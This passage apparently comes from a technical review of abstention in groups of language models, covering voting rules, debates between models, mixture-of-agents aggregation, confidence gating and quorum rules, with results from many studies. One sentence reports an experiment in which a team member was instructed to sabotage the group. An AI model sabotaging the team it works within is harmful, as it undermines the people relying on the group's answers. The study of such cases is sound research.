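A member can abstain without being instructed to. Its reasoning may reach the token limit before it gives an answer, or the program reading its output may fail to find one. In Ali's science tests, the token limit cut off about 10% of the samples from GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron-3-Nano but almost none from Gemma-4-31B. In the forensics tasks, the best model left 25% of its attempts unanswered and GPT-OSS-20B left 97%.

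A model that reasons at length may run out of tokens on the hard questions where its vote would be most useful, so these abstentions don't necessarily come from the least-informed members. In that case, raising the token limit or asking the model for a final answer may work better than any change to the voting rule.

The result also depends on how the program counts missing answers. Suppose ten of 24 samples are cut off, eight give the right answer and six give a wrong one. Ali treats a missing answer as an option that can win but is never right, so the group fails because the ten missing answers outnumber the eight right ones. If the program ignores missing answers, the right answer wins 8–6. This second rule treats missing answers as true abstentions, but it can let one or two complete samples decide the vote. The designer should record how many votes each decision rested on and check whether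 the conclusions change under the other rule. In the TruthfulQA study, treating cut-off answers as missing barely changed the share of groups that gained, from 4.7% to 4.6%.

### Comparing four rules on held-out questions

A designer can find out whether abstention helps a particular group by comparing the best single member, an equal vote, a gated vote and a weighted vote:

1. Every member answers the same labelled questions. The program saves each answer with its confidence, its cost in tokens and whether it was cut off.
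2. The designer splits the questions into a tuning set and a test set. All samples for a question go into the same set, since otherwise the rules could be tuned on the questions that later test them.
3. On the tuning set, the designer picks the best single member, the cutoff for the gate and the weights. The options should include a gate that admits everyone and a weight of zero.
4. The designer decides how to handle ties and missing answers, and keeps this the same for all four rules.
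5. The program applies each rule once to the test set. If the group draws several samples per question, the best single member should get the same budget and vote among its own samples.
6. For each rule, the designer reports the cost and the shares of questions answered rightly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the group answers. Accuracy among the answered questions can look impressive when coverage is low, as a panel of four models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows. On the mathematics problems of OlympiadBench, its results work out as follows:

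| The panel answers | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 73.4% | 26.6% | 0% | 73.4% |
| If at least three agree | 63.8% | 8.0% | 28.2% | 88.8% |
| If all four agree | 49.4% | 4.0% | 46.6% | 92.5% |

Requiring all four to agree gives the highest accuracy but the fewest right answers. Which row is best depends on how bad an error is compared with no decision (see "Quorums, voting thresholds and dissenting or hostile members"). A gate that requires a fixed level of confidence can also lower coverage, because there may be questions on which no sample qualifies. A gate that keeps the most confident 10% of samples always leaves some to vote.

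Detecting a small difference between two rules takes a large test set. Suppose that on 7% of questions, exactly one of the two rules is right, which is about how often delegation and the majority differed on the contested MMLU-Pro questions. It then takes roughly 2,800 questions to distinguish a gain of one percentage point from chance. With 300 questions, the difference would have to be about three points. If no rule clearly beats the best single member at the same cost and coverage, the other members should abstain on that kind of question.

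## Abstention in debates between models

In a debate, members read one another's answers before the vote, so a weak member can lower the group's accuracy even if it never votes. A designer therefore has to decide separately whether each member joins the discussion and whether it votes.

### What discussion does to accuracy

Choi and colleagues, whose tests favoured plain voting over debate, also proposed a mathematical explanation. In their model, a member's belief about a question consists of a count for each possible answer. A member with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round, members see everyone's latest answers, including their own, and add one to an answer's count each time it appears.

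Suppose five members all start with these counts. On average, three of their five answers are right, so a member's belief goes from 3 out of 5 to 6 out of 10, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, four right answers would raise it to 70% and two would lower it to 50%, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. Choi and colleagues proved that debate is a martingale if each member's chance of being right equals the average among the members it hears from. The proof also assumes that members count answers without judging the arguments behind them.

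The majority vote can still become less accurate, because members that have read the same answers are more likely to be wrong at the same time. In this example, one round of debate lowers the majority's accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%, although each member's accuracy stays at 60%. The loss was larger in the experiments. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy over seven benchmarks, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%.

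Choi and colleagues improved debate by protecting the majority's answer. In one version, a member whose answer matched the previous round's majority had to keep it. This raised the accuracy of two-round debate with Qwen2.5-7B from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

The same model can be applied to the opening case, in which one member is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. Suppose each member's counts add up to ten. On average, 2.1 of the three first answers are right, so after one round the strong member's chance of being right falls from 9/10 to 11.1/13, or 85.4%, while each weak member's rises from 60% to 62.3%. If the weak members then abstain from the vote, the group is right 85.4% of the time. To get back to 90%, they must also stay silent during the debate, or the program must count the strong member's first answer.

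### A weaker member in the discussion

Real models don't just count answers, so a good argument could in principle protect a strong member from weak ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this with groups of three models that debated for two rounds and then voted. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all from 2023 or 2024. The tasks were general knowledge (MMLU), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Working alone on MMLU, GPT-4o-mini was right 82.6% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The table shows how often the majority was right before and after the debate.

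| Members | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
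| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Weak members lowered accuracy through both their votes and their arguments. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, but a group of GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 65.8% in a plain vote and 58.8% after the debate. A group of two Llamas and one Mistral ended up below a single Llama on all three tasks.

Mistral's presence explains only part of the loss, however. Three Llamas debating also lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points, about half as much as the two Llamas with Mistral. A Mistral partner hardly affected two copies of GPT-4o-mini, since changes of about two points are within the margin of error. The group with one of each model gained from debate on two tasks, so a weaker member doesn't always make debate harmful.

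Members that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other member agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told members that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes.

### Teams with an expert

A group might avoid these losses if it knew which member to follow. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of four. Members first answered privately, then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority decided.

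Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a disaster. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates. A ranking's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its correct position. Each team consisted of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both, and one member, the expert, received the information needed for a good ranking. The table shows the average errors.

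| Task | Expert alone | Team unaware who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues split the team's shortfall into a failure to identify the expert and a failure to use the expert's knowledge. On the first two tasks, telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference, so nearly all of the shortfall came from not using the expert's knowledge. On the third, naming the expert removed a little under half of the shortfall. Discussion alone can't explain the shortfall, because teams of four experts did about as well as one expert.

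The transcripts suggest that members compromised when they should have deferred. In one, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the Moon list, and a non-expert proposed putting it in the middle. Teams that compromised more had larger shortfalls on Moon Survival and Student Body President, and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. These are only correlations, and they weren't statistically significant on Lost at Sea. An automatic search for better instructions also supports this explanation. The instructions it found told members to copy the expert's ranking exactly, which amounts to having the others abstain. They cut the Moon Survival error from 23.2 to 16.8, still higher than the expert's own error of 13.6.

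The shortfall also grew as teams went from two to four and eight members, even when everyone knew who the expert was. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result barely changed. They suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's, though they ran only three trials per condition (see "Quorums, voting thresholds and dissenting or hostile members").

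### How large is the loss on ordinary questions?

Pappu and colleagues also gave their teams 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The teams mixed OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, with Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models are now at least a year old. In an "opt-out" version, members could stay silent in any round if they had nothing to add. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

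| Benchmark | Plain vote | Team | Team with opt-out | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 (GPT-5) | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 78 | 78.0 (o4-mini) | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 48 | 52.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 31 | 29.0 (GPT-5) | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 71 | 73.5 (GPT-4o-mini) | 79.0 |

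The paper's main claim is that teams do 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, where the "best member" is whichever one happened to be right on each question. Nobody could choose that member every time without an answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team scored 28% and the "best member" 47.5%, a relative loss of 41.1%. Compared with the best single model, the teams were at most two points behind on four benchmarks, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions. They were clearly worse only on MATH-500, where two of the four members scored below 40% alone.

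The teams also beat a plain vote on every benchmark, by as much as 14 points. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but their teams were made up of copies of one model, whereas these had members of very different ability. Discussion may have helped by persuading weaker members to adopt the stronger ones' answers. A designer who knows which model is strongest could get about the same accuracy with less computation by using it alone.

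When Pappu and colleagues told the teams which member was best informed about each question, accuracy rose to 83% on GPQA Diamond and 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, above that of the best single model. They identified that member using the answer key. A real group would need another way to tell which member is best informed.

The opt-out version directly tests the effect of silence. Compared with the ordinary team, it changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 points, with an average gain of two. The largest gain was on MATH-500, where the members were weakest. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because members chose when to be silent and still voted when they were.

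### Exchanging confidence

Members could also tell one another how sure they are. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended Choi and colleagues' model so that confident answers add more to a member's counts than unsure ones. They proved that, with this change, a member's chance of being right rises on average. The proof assumes that members are copies of one model, that they all hear one another and that confident answers are right more often than unsure ones.

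In the earlier example with five members, suppose three answers are right and two are wrong. If each right answer adds 0.8 to the counts and each wrong one adds 0.5, a member's belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 5.4/8.4, or 64%. If the wrong answers have the higher confidence and the two values are swapped, that belief falls to 4.5/8.1, or 56%. The benefit therefore depends on the assumption that right answers come with higher confidence, which often fails for untrained models (see "Telling whether a model is informed about a question").

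Zhu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to consider other members' scores. Five copies then debated for five rounds. On eight sets of questions, the two models' results ranged from 0.1 percentage points below those of a plain vote to 6.2 points above, with an average gain of 1.9. Some of this gain may come from the training, since the plain vote used untrained models. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained other copies to combine answers but not to state confidence. The copies that stated confidence outperformed these by 1.6 points on average.

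A program can also use confidence to limit how much a discussion changes the votes. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) tested this in debates between two members. Each member answers privately, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The program keeps the first answer unless the member's confidence, measured in log-odds, rises by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 70% to 80% (0.54 in log-odds) would be enough, but a rise from 50% to 60% (0.41) would not. The researchers set the thresholds using labelled questions.

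In a second version, if one member starts out much more confident than the other, only the confident one presents its reasoning. The less confident member reads it and can still vote. Tests of both versions covered 30 combinations of model pair and benchmark, using open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The group's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than in ordinary debate, while accuracy was similar. The method is therefore most useful for deciding when the group should abstain.

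Elahi and colleagues also had to adjust the group's confidence for shared evidence. If two independent members are each 80% confident in the same answer, it has a 94% chance of being right. But after a discussion, the second member may only be repeating the first one's reasoning, so the researchers multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount between 0 and 1, which they estimated from labelled questions. A discount of one half would lower the 94% to 80%.

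*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that skips debate when it seems unnecessary. One model, the leader, first answers alone, and the program accepts the answer if the word probabilities indicate little doubt. Otherwise, the leader consults other models one at a time, starting with one that challenges its answer. These models join the discussion but don't vote, because only the leader's answer counts. The method was about as accurate as full debate and used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model.

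Yoa and colleagues proved that consulting others raises accuracy by at least

share of questions on which the leader is unsure × chance that a consulted model is right × improvement when it is.

If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, at least one consulted model is right on half of those, and seeing a right answer raises the leader's chance of answering correctly by 20 percentage points, the leader's overall accuracy rises by at least three points. But the proof assumes that the leader does no worse than before when every consulted model is wrong. Wynn and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, since the models they studied often gave up right answers after reading wrong ones.

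### Members that give in

Newer models also tend to converge without becoming much more accurate. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model debate for three rounds, testing Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B separately. For comparison, other copies reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's. Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, but all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone.

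On questions where the members initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate reduced the effective number of votes to 1.02–1.07. When members reconsidered alone instead, the effective number was 1.70–2.10. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the group settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. A unanimous vote after such a debate therefore provides little more evidence than one member's vote.

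Batra and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B responded about twice as strongly to another member's reasoning without its final answer as to the answer without the reasoning. Hiding an uninformed member's answer is therefore not enough to remove its influence. Describing its track record to the other members may work better. In all three models, information about a speaker's strong or poor record on similar questions had more effect than being told that the speaker was a professor or an ordinary member of the public. The experiment measured influence but did not test whether groups with this information made better decisions.

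*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied groups of two or three larger models, including GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, on 50 opinion questions. Members ended with the option they had first chosen in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. The agreement they expressed was a poor guide to whether they switched. Members instructed to be friendly expressed strong agreement in 71–96% of replies, compared with 10–19% when the instruction was hostile. The questions had no right answers, and members agreed with most messages even without any instruction about tone, so they often had little reason to switch. The results don't show how firmly such models would defend a correct answer.

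Members that switch answers may also still have the information that led to their first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked a model questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model answered alone, then answered again after three scripted members all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Spain never appeared in the conversation, so the researchers could look for it in the model's internal activations as a sign of its original reasoning.

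The models switched to the wrong answer between 8% (Qwen3.5-4B) and 90% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the time. When a model switched, the researchers checked whether its original country was among the 100 words or word parts that its activations most strongly indicated. The original country appeared there more often than an unrelated country, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that a switched vote isn't always a sign of persuasion. It doesn't prove that the models still believed their first answer, since a model can work out the country again from the question.

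When Qwen3.5-4B's own first answer was hidden from it, the model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. A debate should therefore show each member its first answer, and the program should save that answer in case the discussion makes the vote worse.

### When the weak member has the missing fact

Keeping weak members silent protects the others from bad arguments, but it can deprive them of facts. Suppose the evidence that everyone has leads to the right answer on 70% of questions. One member has poor judgement but has a private document that settles 20% of questions, whether or not the shared evidence is misleading. If this member stays silent, the group is right on 70% of questions. If it shares the document and the others read it correctly, the group is right on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%.

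Once a member has shared its document, the others know everything it knew. Its vote then adds only its own reading of the evidence, which is a reason for it to speak but not vote. Its vote could still help if the member mostly makes mistakes on different questions from the others.

In another version of Pappu and colleagues' Student Body President task, each of the four members received private information about a different candidate. The information common to all four pointed to the wrong ranking, and only their combined private information showed which candidate was best. A single model with all the information had an average error of 2.6, compared with 5.0 for the teams. The teams' error fell to 3.8 when they knew who had information about which candidate. If any member had stayed silent, even one with poor overall judgement, the team would have lost that member's private information about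 one candidate.

Telling members what each of them knows may be more useful than telling them whom to follow. It halved the shortfall here, whereas identifying the expert hardly helped in the Moon Survival task. But it made almost no difference when Pappu and colleagues divided the Moon Survival information among the members, so it isn't a general solution.

Confidence is also less useful when members hold private facts. Members that share misleading evidence may all be confident, and if a program skips discussion when no member is in doubt, the remaining member's facts would never be shared. In the Anthropic test described by Azhar and Warren, the group failed for the related reason that members with the decisive facts were outnumbered. If members have different documents or tools, they should exchange facts even when their first answers agree.

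### A protocol that separates speaking from voting

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Each member answers privately and states its confidence. The program saves both.
2. If all members have the same information and their answers are confident enough, the program counts the votes and skips the discussion.
3. Otherwise, each member shares the facts that the others may lack, with the source passage where possible. It doesn't argue for an answer.
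4. Each member answers again, with its own first answer and everyone's facts in view.
5. The program accepts a changed answer only if the member's calibrated confidence has risen enough.
6. Members that are informed about the question vote. The others abstain, even if they have contributed facts.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure. Private first answers have the most support, since a vote on them is often as good as a debate. Elahi and colleagues tested step 5, but only with two members. Yoa and colleagues tested a form of speaking without voting, but they used the same leader for every question instead of choosing voters according to their knowledge. Step 3 is the least certain because members may present guesses as facts, and reasoning can persuade even without a stated answer. The program should therefore check quoted passages against their sources.

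A designer can test whether weaker members should abstain from voting by saving every member's first and final answers on a set of labelled questions, then recounting the votes without those members, using either set of answers. This takes little computation. Testing whether they should stay silent takes more, because the designer has to run the debate again without their messages. If removing their votes restores the group's accuracy, they can keep speaking. If accuracy recovers only when they are silent, their arguments are lowering it, and the designer should limit them to sharing facts or leave them out of the discussion.

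## Abstention when one model merges the answers of others

In a mixture of agents, members don't vote. A weak member can affect the result only through the draft that the aggregator reads, so the designer can't limit its influence by weighting votes.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built a system that used six open models in three layers. In the first layer, each model drafted an answer. In the second, each read all six drafts and wrote a new one. In the third, Qwen1.5-110B merged the six new drafts, bringing the total to 13 model calls per question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical user requests, a GPT-4 model compared each response with a reference response and preferred the system's 65.1% of the time, after a correction for length. GPT-4o, the best single model in the comparison, scored 57.5%.

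### Why a draft isn't a vote

The aggregator doesn't count votes, so no draft is pivotal in the usual sense. It can follow five drafts against one, follow the one, or write something that appears in none of them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". A GPT-4 judge gave one of the six drafts a preference score of 0.99 and the others between 0 and 0.35. The merged response also scored 0.99, so the five poor drafts did no harm, whereas in a vote five wrong answers would have defeated one right one.

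The number of drafts that give an answer still matters to some extent. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to merge short answers. On 197 questions with conflicting drafts, changing how often each answer appeared changed accuracy by about eight percentage points. Weak or duplicated drafts can therefore outweigh a good one, as in a vote, but the voting formulas for weights and cutoffs don't apply. The nearest equivalent of a pivotal vote is a draft whose removal changes the final answer, and the designer can identify such a draft only by rerunning the aggregator without it.

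A model can abstain by sending the aggregator no draft, or it can send a draft marked as uncertain. The second option resembles a vote with less weight, except that the aggregator determines how much less.

### Mixed models or repeated drafts

Wang and colleagues reported that six different models wrote more useful drafts than one model answering six times, with two-layer scores of 61.3% and 56.7% respectively. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got the opposite result by repeating a better model. They again had Qwen1.5-110B merge six drafts, but took all six from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, so the five weaker models in effect abstained. This scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for one draft from each model and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. It also matched the three-layer mixture with seven model calls instead of 13.

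Li and colleagues suspect that the original comparison repeated a weaker model, and the original paper's results support this. When Qwen1.5-110B wrote all the drafts, the score was 56.7%, the same as in that comparison. When WizardLM wrote them, the score was 63.8%, higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

Their other experiments used questions with definite answers and three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for reasoning about code (CRUX) and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics (MATH). They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

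| Drafts | Aggregator | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the task's best model answers alone) | None | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Two from each model | Qwen2-7B | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures on that task | Qwen2-7B | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six from the task's best model | Qwen2-7B | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Six from the task's best model | The same model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

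Repeated drafts beat every mixture on every task, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. On code and mathematics, a single answer from the best model also beat every mixture.

The paper's main result, a margin of 3.8 points, depends on the designer knowing which model is best for each task. A designer who doesn't know this has to choose one combination of models for all three tasks. Under that constraint, six drafts from the coding model, the best model on average, scored 59.7%, and two mixtures of the coding and mathematics models scored slightly higher, at 59.9% and 60.0%.

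To estimate how much quality and diversity matter, Li and colleagues fitted the equation

accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

to about 70 sets of drafts per task. Quality is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts. Diversity is the Vendi score, which measures how many effectively different responses a set contains. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 2.6 points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. For diversity, the gains were 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points. Both helped, but quality helped more. These figures depend on how widely the two happened to vary in this experiment, so they aren't a general exchange rate.

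Mixing worked best when the models were about equally good. In one test, the aggregator had already merged 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B on MMLU questions. Adding drafts from Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as accurate on MMLU, raised accuracy by around two points. Adding drafts from the coding model, which is five points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Even with equally good models, mixing wasn't always best. Three drafts each from Qwen and Llama led to 70.7% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for six from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama.

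### Results with newer models

Merging still helps some newer models. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods that all run on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A mixture of agents averaged 77.7% over nine benchmarks, against 74.2% for a single answer and 76.3% for a vote among repeated samples. About four-fifths of the gain over a single answer came from two benchmarks, one on programming and one on medical diagnosis. In *PoTRE* (2026), a structured merging step for Gemini 3 Flash's answers scored 39.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 38.1% for a majority vote. The paper credits the merging step with recovering correct answers that were in the minority.

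In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) found that merging did badly on 42 mostly open-ended tasks. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the drafts. Either Claude Sonnet merged them, or a panel of Sonnet and two other models picked one. Judges then compared the result with a single response from Opus. The win rate was 18% for the merged responses and 81% for the picked drafts. Since the panel that picked the drafts also judged them, the researchers repeated the comparison with independent judges, and the rates became 31% and 61%.

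This contradicts the earlier studies, in which merging beat picking. One possible reason is that the aggregator, Sonnet, is smaller than Opus. Merging replaced the strong models' text with Sonnet's, whereas picking left it unchanged. In the earlier studies, the aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, was one of the better draft writers. A designer whose aggregator is weaker than the best draft writer should therefore try picking as well as merging.

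### Declining a task and saying why

A model can also decline and give a reason. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in an assistant for online merchants. A coordinating model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passes each request to a smaller specialist based on Qwen3-32B. One specialist builds lists of customers, and another answers questions about a shop's performance.

Before the training, the specialists often attempted requests they couldn't fulfil. When a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, the specialist searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old". The coordinator then reported that there were no such customers, although the system can't filter by age or gender. After the training, specialists that can't fulfil a request return one of four reasons with a short explanation, which the coordinator uses to choose its next step.

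| Reason | Example of a request | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Customers who might buy shoes wholesale | Asks what would indicate wholesale interest |
| Insufficient input | Customers who bought French horns, trombones or trumpets | Asks which products the merchant means |
| Missing capability | Men aged 30 to 50 | Explains the limit and suggests filters that exist |
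| Misrouting | Customers who visited repeatedly but never bought | Has another specialist tag these customers first |

To create the training data, human annotators first labelled 1,202 requests, 602 of which called for abstention. Xie and colleagues used these labels to refine the instructions for four judge models, which then labelled real requests. An abstention label counted only if all four judges agreed on the reason. The final training set had about 12,800 requests to answer and 1,086 to decline.

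Training raised the share of the specialists' responses that were correct from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without training, resulted in only 70.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from requests about customer lists, about 24% of which called for abstention, compared with under 2% of those about shop performance. In a separate test on 2,000 real requests, experts rated 84% of the whole assistant's responses as satisfactory, up from 71.5%. When the specialists declined a request, they were right to do so 93% of the time, but they still attempted 30% of the requests they should have declined.

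Xie and colleagues didn't test specialists that decline without giving a reason, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the explanations. Their coordinator also sends each request to a chosen specialist instead of merging several drafts.

### What a reason adds

Reasons could be even more useful to an aggregator with several drafts. Suppose 10% of questions lack a fact that is needed to answer them. Each of three models independently declines 80% of these questions. It also declines 20% of the other questions, because it doesn't know the answer. If two models send nothing and the third sends an answer, the chance that the question can't be answered is

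(0.1 × 0.8² × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.0128 / 0.0416 = 31%.

Without accurate reasons for the abstentions, the aggregator can't determine whether to use the remaining draft or ask the user for the missing fact. If both abstaining models report insufficient knowledge, the aggregator can use the draft. If they report that the question leaves out a price, the aggregator can check whether the price is missing. A draft might also be missing because of a technical failure, in which case the program should run the model again.

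The reasons given for abstaining can also be wrong. Xie and colleagues' judges were 33% to 83% accurate on the ambiguous requests among the 602 that called for abstention. They often confused ambiguity with insufficient input, which does little harm because both lead to a question for the user. Mistaking insufficient input for a missing capability is worse, because it can end a task that one question would have saved.

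### Filter, label or leave it to the aggregator

A designer can first try filtering drafts before they reach the aggregator. Kim tested this on 200 factual questions from the FRAMES benchmark. Two groups of three models wrote the drafts. The weaker group was Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Haiku 4.5, and the stronger group was Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5.6 Luna's final answers that were right.

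| What the aggregator received | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| One draft and two slots marked as empty | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| The same draft three times | 38.8 | 58.7 |
| Three different drafts | 41.5 | 62.0 |

All three weaker models should have abstained, because the aggregator did best without their drafts. One weak draft did less harm than three, although Kim gives no margin of error for the difference. The stronger models' drafts were worth merging, but Gemini 3.8 Flash alone scored 61.5% in a separate run, so the other two stronger models may have added almost nothing.

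Filtering can also remove useful drafts. Chu (2026), in *MMoA*, trained a gate that activates fewer models. It scored 58.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.8% for the full mixture, and improved runtime efficiency by at most 4.6%. Maryanskyy and colleagues' formula for picking a draft shows what a weaker model's draft has to contribute. If s is the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the picker achieves, an extra draft helps when

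s × rise in the quality of the best draft > (1 − s) × fall in average quality.

If the best draft improves by 2 points on average and the average draft gets 10 points worse, s must exceed 83%. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku, the win rate rose from 61% to 73% with independent judges. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Kim tested removing a draft when the model that wrote it has low confidence on that question, although this would be the closest equivalent to an uninformed voter abstaining.

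Another option is to keep the drafts but label their quality. Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReM-MoA* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a plain mixture, accuracy on a version of MMLU fell from 61.5% with one layer to 52.4% with nine, as errors passed from layer to layer. In their system, a reviewer model compares the drafts, scores each one and explains the score. Models in later layers then receive different selections of the best and worst drafts, with the scores and explanations. This system reached 68.9% with nine layers. Removing the explanations lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on average over five benchmarks, while giving every model in a layer the same selection lowered it by 2.5.

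The reviewer assigned the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether an aggregator benefits from the models' self-reported confidence. In debates, models trained to state their confidence benefited from exchanging it. A designer who wants to try this in a mixture should calibrate each model's confidence first.

The simplest option is to give the aggregator every draft and let it ignore the bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that merged responses tended to resemble the better drafts, so aggregators do this to some extent. But Kim's results with the weaker group show that even a recent model doesn't do it reliably.

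Giving the aggregator the source documents may help, but the drafts can still lower its accuracy. On FRAMES questions with documents, Kim's aggregator was right 47.2% of the time with drafts alone, 65.6% with documents alone and 65.7% with both. On 100 questions from another benchmark, MultiHopRAG, the figures were 74.7%, 91.0% and 80.7%. The designer should therefore also test the aggregator with the documents alone, and have every other model abstain if it does best that way.

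## Quorums, voting thresholds and dissenting or hostile members

A program that counts votes needs a rule for abstentions. Depending on that rule, the same votes can lead to approval, rejection or no decision.

### Counting a vote with abstentions

Suppose five models review a piece of code. Two vote to approve it, one votes to reject it and two abstain.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Approved, 2 of 3 |
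| More than half of all members | No decision, since neither side has three votes |
| At least two-thirds of the votes cast | Approved, exactly two-thirds |
| More than two-thirds of the votes cast | Not approved |
| Majority of votes cast, if at least three members vote | Approved |
| Majority of votes cast, if at least four members vote | No decision |
| Majority of votes cast, if at least four members are present | Approved, since abstaining members are present |
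| One vote against is enough to reject | Rejected |

*Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) lists four groups whose majority a rule can require: all seats on the committee, the filled seats, the members present, and the members that vote. Under the first three, abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because approval takes the same number of votes either way. Only the fourth leaves the decision to the members that vote. The designer also has to define "present". If two models on a committee of five fail to vote because they crashed, only three members are present, and two votes are a majority of them.

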